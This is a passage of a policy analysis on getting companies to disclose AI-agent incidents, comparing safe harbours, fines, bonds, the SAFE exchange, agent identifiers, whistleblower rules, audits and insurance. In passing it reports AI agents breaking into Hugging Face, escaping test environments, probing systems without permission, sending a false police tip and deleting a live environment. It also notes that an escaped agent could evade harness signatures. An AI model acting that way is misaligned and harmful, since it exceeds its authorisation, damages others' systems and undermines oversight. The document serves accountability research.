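| A safe harbour halves *D* | $5 million | $4 million | Silence |
| Better detection doubles *q* | $10 million | $8 million | Silence |
| Both of these | $5 million | $8 million | Naming AI |
| Only a $70 million fine for silence | $10 million | $11 million | Naming AI |

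If *D* is halved, the company is better off disclosing once the chance of exposure, *q*, passes one in eight, instead of one in four. Doubling *q* from one in ten to one in five then takes it past that threshold, but neither change is enough alone.

### Forms of safe harbour

A safe harbour shields those who report in good faith from some penalties or from some uses of the report. How much it reduces *D* depends on what makes up *D*. Suppose the $10 million consists of $5 million in lost sales, $4 million in lawsuits and $1 million in fines. Waiving the fines would reduce *D* to $9 million. Keeping the report out of court could save up to $4 million more, but less if plaintiffs can prove their case from other evidence. Even if both protections worked perfectly, they would only halve *D*.

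Keeping the report confidential could also prevent the lost sales, but customers wouldn't learn that AI was involved, because the company would have told only a regulator or other companies.

Each form needs exceptions:

| Form | What the company gains | What it should exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on penalties | A smaller fine, or none | Deliberate violations, false reports, reports filed after a journalist or regulator has asked, and faults the company had already promised to repair |
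| Limits on use in court | Plaintiffs can't use the report as evidence | The logs and other underlying facts, and the victim's right to compensation |
| Limits on publication | Officials keep its name, or the whole report, confidential | Warnings to the people affected, and dangers that nobody has fixed |

The first row resembles aviation's waiver of penalties, which doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. The other two rows resemble measures in an academic proposal led by Noam Kolt at the University of Toronto. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of the proposal by IAPS, a think tank that contributed to it, lists protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and anonymized reports that wouldn't damage a developer's reputation.

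Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes a broader bargain called the "carrot", in which developers get immunity from liability if they take measures such as outside audits and transparency disclosures. This could encourage useful precautions, but because the immunity depends on a company's general conduct, a company that had passed its audit could still describe its next failure as "user error". To discourage that, lawmakers would have to make immunity for a failure depend on an accurate report of it.

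### Do safe harbours protect negligent companies?

A company that expects lenient treatment may take less care. In the example, whether it does depends on whether detection also improves. Currently, a company that chooses the cheaper option stays silent and expects to lose $4 million per failure. With both reforms, it names AI and loses $5 million, so it has slightly more reason to prevent failures.

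A safe harbour without better detection is harder to defend. It leads the company to disclose only if it lowers *D* below $4 million, and each failure then costs the company less than it did when the company stayed silent. Even the combined reform cuts the cost of a failure from $10 million to $5 million for companies that would have disclosed anyway.

The other worry is that victims lose evidence. If the grocer's customer with the nut allergy can't use the engineer's report, he may be unable to prove that the company knew of earlier omissions. This matters less if the grocer would never have written a candid report without protection, but lawmakers can't tell in advance which companies those are. The safest compromise is probably to protect the analysis but let victims use the support tickets, prompts and logs, which companies would have to keep. The customer would have to do more work,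 but he could still establish what the grocer knew.

Haykel also discusses a "net", a no-fault scheme that compensates victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. The customer wouldn't need the engineer's analysis under such a scheme, so protecting it would do him little harm. He would still have to know that AI was involved to make a claim.

### What the Frontier Model Forum wants

The largest developers have argued for protection through confidentiality. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives its position in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). It wants governments to require reports only of precisely defined incidents, and prefers voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings. It argues that companies will share less information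 with each other if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use it only for safety and security purposes. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but doesn't describe them.

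Its argument about fear is sound but incomplete. Engineers at competing companies probably do speak more freely if regulators aren't listening. But a private channel lowers *D* by keeping the public out, and it doesn't raise *q*, so a company can hide its most embarrassing failures even from its peers. OpenAI and Anthropic had both belonged to the agreement for more than a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, yet Anthropic began searching for similar cases only after OpenAI's public statement. Nobody outside the companies knows what they had told each other before then.

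The Forum also warns that companies will file premature, unreliable reports if a short deadline requires them to know the root cause. That is a good reason to give companies time for the analysis, but a weaker reason to let them delay a first notice that AI was involved.

### The SAFE proposal

On August 4, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced a more demanding proposal, a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). NVIDIA, Cisco, Red Hat, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face itself and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, wrote the draft. The exchange would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and publish recommendations. It is modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA compares an agent's harness,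 the software that lets it use tools and monitors everything it does, to a flight recorder.

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report an AI system that:

- accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorization;
- breaches confidential information; or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

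They would also report certain near misses and preserve the prompts, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials involved. The draft has a timetable:

| When | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organizations |
| Within 72 hours | Notify customers whose data was credibly exposed |
| Within four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
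| Within 30 days | Publish preliminary findings, when appropriate |
| Within 90 days | Report on repairs |

One clause addresses the usual excuses: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company whose agent mistook a real system for a simulation, as Anthropic's models did, could give that as an explanation but would still have to report the event. The duty works like an involvement trigger, because nobody has to decide first whether the model or the person who configured the test was at fault.

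Axios notes that SAFE has no safe harbour. The newsletter TinyFish quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could therefore demand the prompts and tool calls a member had kept for SAFE. This is good for victims, but it means the proposal copies NASA's confidentiality without the waiver that gives pilots a personal reason to report. Members would also lose much of the confidentiality after 30 days if they published their findings.

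The alliance is relying on cybersecurity's existing habit of sharing threat information. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but he works for one of the companies that drafted the proposal. The companies with most to lose may not join. Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI and Anthropic weren't members, although their models' escapes had prompted much of the concern. SAFE also has a free-rider problem, because it intends to publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings that a company could use without reporting anything.

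In September 2026, OpenAI announced its own framework for reporting misalignment (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). A company that writes and applies its own framework may disclose a great deal, but outsiders still depend on its judgment and its willingness to keep disclosing.

### Fines for silence and credit for coming forward

Lawmakers could instead raise *C*, the cost of being caught. With *D* and *q* unchanged, *C* would have to exceed $100 million to make disclosure cheaper than silence, which would require a fine of more than $60 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would raise the expected cost of silence by $100,000. A fine equal to the $1.5 million that Cruise paid the road safety agency would raise it by $150,000. But if a safe harbour halved *D*, or better detection doubled *q*, a fine of just over $10 million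 would be enough.

A regulator can also set lower fines for companies that report their own violations. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell explained the logic in a 1994 paper, *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Suppose the fine for breaking a safety rule is $50 million and the regulator catches one violation in ten, so a company that hides a violation expects to pay $5 million. If the regulator offers a fine of $4.9 million to any company that confesses, a company that cares only about fines will confess. It still has almost as much reason to obey the rule, because breaking it now costs $4.9 million instead of an expected $5 million.

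Kaplow and Shavell identified two gains from self-reporting. The regulator doesn't have to spend money finding the violators who confess, and those violators pay a known amount instead of risking a much larger one, which cautious companies prefer. But the regulator must keep catching some of the violators who don't confess, because without that threat nobody would pay $4.9 million voluntarily.

Naming AI has costs besides the fine, and these can make silence cheaper. A company that confesses would lose $14.9 million: the $4.9 million fine plus $10 million in lost sales and lawsuits. Silence would cost it, on average, 0.1 × ($40 million + $50 million) = $9 million. Even with no fine, confessing would cost $10 million, which is still more than silence. If a safe harbour cut the other losses to $5 million, any fine under $4 million would make confessing cheaper than silence.

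The credit should also shrink the longer a company waits to report. If a company could still get full credit after a journalist called, it would have no reason to report earlier. A regulator might give full credit for a report made within two weeks of discovery, half credit for a later one, and none once someone else has raised the matter.

Fines for failing to report incidents, like broad reporting duties, give companies a reason not to look for them. Kolt's proposal would partly counter this by penalizing negligent as well as deliberate misreporting, so a company could be liable for failing to look. Courts would then have to decide how hard a reasonable company would look, and there is no settled standard for AI agents.

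### A bond that companies earn back

Kolt and his co-authors also suggested a way to raise *C* without a new law. Developers would pay a deposit when they joined a reporting scheme and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. IAPS calls the arrangement "bondlike".

In the model, losing a bond has the same effect as a fine. If a company would forfeit $20 million when caught hiding an incident, the expected cost of silence rises by 0.1 × $20 million = $2 million, to $6 million, which is still less than $10 million. To work by itself, a bond would have to exceed $60 million, and leaving that much with the scheme would cost the company over $3 million a year at an interest rate of 5%. But the scheme would already hold the money, so it wouldn't need to win a lawsuit to collect.

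Repaying the bond in instalments also weakens the incentive to report, because the company has less to lose each year. Once it has recovered 80% of a $60 million bond, hiding an incident puts only $12 million at risk. Members could top up the bond, but companies may be reluctant to join a voluntary scheme that requires repeated payments. The bond also works only if someone can judge good faith, because a developer with no incidents and a developer that hides all of them send in the same number of reports.

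### Linking an agent to its operator

Most of these ideas depend on raising *q*, and one way is to make it easier to see whose agent did something. GovAI recommended in September 2026 that governments require more reliable attribution of agents. A system of identifiers could work much like number plates:

1. A company registers its agent and receives a digital key.
2. The harness uses the key to sign every request the agent sends to an outside system. The model itself can't leave the signature off.
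3. The outside system checks the signature and saves the identifier in its own logs.
4. If something goes wrong, the owner of that system takes the identifier to the registry, which contacts the operator.

Such a system might have let the Philadelphia police trace the false tip about a killing to Anthropic within days. Instead, they heard about it from Anthropic 81 days later. The system would also help organizations such as Epoch AI, which couldn't say with confidence which models had attacked its website.

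Some of the components exist. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes work by Okta, which sells identity software, on how agents can prove who they are when they connect to a company's applications. Uber has released parts of a system that reconstructs an agent's actions from prompt to result, and it uses the system on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. Companies can use these tools mainly to monitor their own agents, and outsiders would need access to the identifiers or the records to get the same information.

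Identifiers are least reliable in the most alarming cases. An agent that escapes its test environment may reach the internet by a route that adds no signature, and its requests would look like an ordinary visitor's. A website could block all unsigned requests, but that would shut out people as well. A permanent identifier would also reduce privacy by letting websites track whatever a person's agent did for them. The registry could limit this loss of privacy by revealing the operator only after an incident.

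Identifiers also can't expose a failure that stays inside one company. When the grocer's agent deletes the price list, no outside system receives a signature. But the grocer could give each agent its own account instead of letting it use an engineer's. The internal log would then show that an agent issued the command, and a reviewer, auditor or court could see this even if the grocer blamed a person in its postmortem.

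### Reports from people outside and inside

GovAI points out that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had breached, and the AI developers. The first three could disclose an incident even if the developer stayed silent.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors, 2025) describes outside researchers who find a flaw in an AI model and then tell nobody, or tell only one of the many developers it affects, because they lack legal protection and a place to send the report. The paper proposes a standard report form, legal wording that developers could adopt to protect good-faith research, payments for finding flaws, and a centre that would pass reports to every affected company. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues also supported safe harbours for outside evaluators.

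This kind of safe harbour protects the person who detects the problem, so it raises *q* rather than lowering *D*. It would help with products that anybody can test. For example, a researcher could ask an AI system for a few hundred product descriptions and discover that it drops allergy warnings, but she couldn't use such a test to discover why a checkout had failed on a Saturday.

When a failure happens inside a company, employees are often the only source besides the company itself. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who handle the most serious safety risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, and protects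 employees of deployers as well as developers. But many deployers have few duties to breach yet, because lawmakers postponed those for high-risk systems.

It isn't clear that any of this would have protected the Amazon employees who told the Financial Times about Kiro. They went to a newspaper instead of an authority, nobody has suggested that the outage threatened a catastrophe, and calling a failure "user error" usually isn't illegal.

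Stronger whistleblower protection could still make disclosure more likely. If five people know that AI caused a failure and each has a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. Raising each person's chance to 4.4% doubles the total to about 20%. But the company can respond by telling fewer people. If only two know, the chance falls back to about 9%. Engineers would then learn less from the failure, as they did when lawyers restricted access to reports on data breaches. Whistleblower protection therefore works better if the company must share its findings with its engineers regardless.

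### Auditors and the December deadlines

An outside auditor can examine records that researchers cannot get. On December 3, 2026, the White House's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of their AI safety accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

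How much this raises *q* depends on what the auditors are allowed to examine. Suppose a company has 500 postmortems that blame human error, but AI played a part in 20 of them. An auditor who rechecks a random 50 against the logs has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If only one postmortem is wrong, the chance is 10%. So audits are much better at catching a company that habitually leaves AI out than one that does it once, provided the logs still exist.

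The companies will choose and presumably pay their auditors, who may not want to lose a client. Kolt's proposal would have regulators approve the auditors, but this helps only a little if the companies still pay them. An auditor may also find a hidden incident and tell only the board. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that in early August the White House showed companies a separate framework for overseeing powerful models, and that its final version had no process for public incident reporting.

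### Insurers' demands for data

Insurers can reward disclosure by making payment depend on it. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim involving AI. If a policy paid the company in the example $7 million when the report showed that AI caused the loss, naming AI would cost the company $3 million overall. That is less than the $4 million expected cost of silence, so the company would have a financial reason to disclose even without a safe harbour or fine.

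Some lawyers in the data breach study told investigators not to write anything down. A requirement like this would also discourage companies from following such advice, because they would lose their payout if they did.

But the company would be telling only its insurer, which has no general duty to tell anyone else. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to pool incident data in a shared database, which might reveal a fault that ten policyholders had each blamed on their own settings. They also want the US government to require disclosure of severe AI incidents, as it does for serious cyberattacks on listed companies, and to set up a voluntary anonymized database modelled on NASA's. Several of the contributors work for insurers that would benefit from better data. That doesn't make the ideas worse, but the market they predict may be further off than they suggest. Few insurers will have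 a reason to ask about AI's part in a failure until more policies mention AI.

Insurance can discourage disclosure too. If premiums rise after each reported failure, a company may prefer to pay for a small one itself.

### How GovAI would combine the measures

GovAI's policy brief of September 18, 2026, combines several of these measures. It recommends piloting safe harbours, which would lower *D*. To raise *q*, governments would require better attribution of agents, specify which data frontier developers must preserve, and order independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The brief would also extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to plan repairs, regulators would check that the repairs were made, and the lessons would be shared with other companies.

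The seven recommendations don't include a larger fine. In the example, one isn't needed if the safe harbour and the detection measures are both strong enough. But if a government piloted a safe harbour first and left detection for later, disclosing would cost companies $5 million and staying silent would cost them $4 million, so most would stay silent. Officials might then conclude that safe harbours don't work.

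GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum disagree most sharply over near misses. GovAI would require companies to report them, while the Forum would leave them to voluntary channels. The Forum could reasonably argue that a vague requirement would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. The anonymized, combined reports that Arnold and Llerena suggest would be a compromise. They would reveal common faults but make it harder to check whether a particular company had left something out.

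These proposals mostly respond to agents that broke into other organizations' systems, and this limits how many deployers they reach. The grocer's deleted price list is a useful test:

| Proposal | Who would take part | Would anyone outside the grocer learn about the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its six members | No |
| SAFE | Developers, deployers and others that join | Probably not, because the agent damaged only the grocer's own system |
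| Kolt's bond | Frontier developers that join | No |
| White House accord | Six companies | No |
| GovAI | Frontier developers | No |
| Trout and colleagues | Any business with the right insurance | Yes, if the grocer makes a claim |

Amazon belongs to the Forum and joined the Open Secure AI Alliance on the day SAFE appeared, but it isn't one of the six companies in the accord. Even as a full participant in SAFE, it might not have had to report the Cost Explorer interruption, since Kiro reportedly deleted an environment that belonged to Amazon itself. It would have had to report the interruption if the draft's "certain near misses" include an agent destroying its operator's own live system, because that system could have been a customer's.
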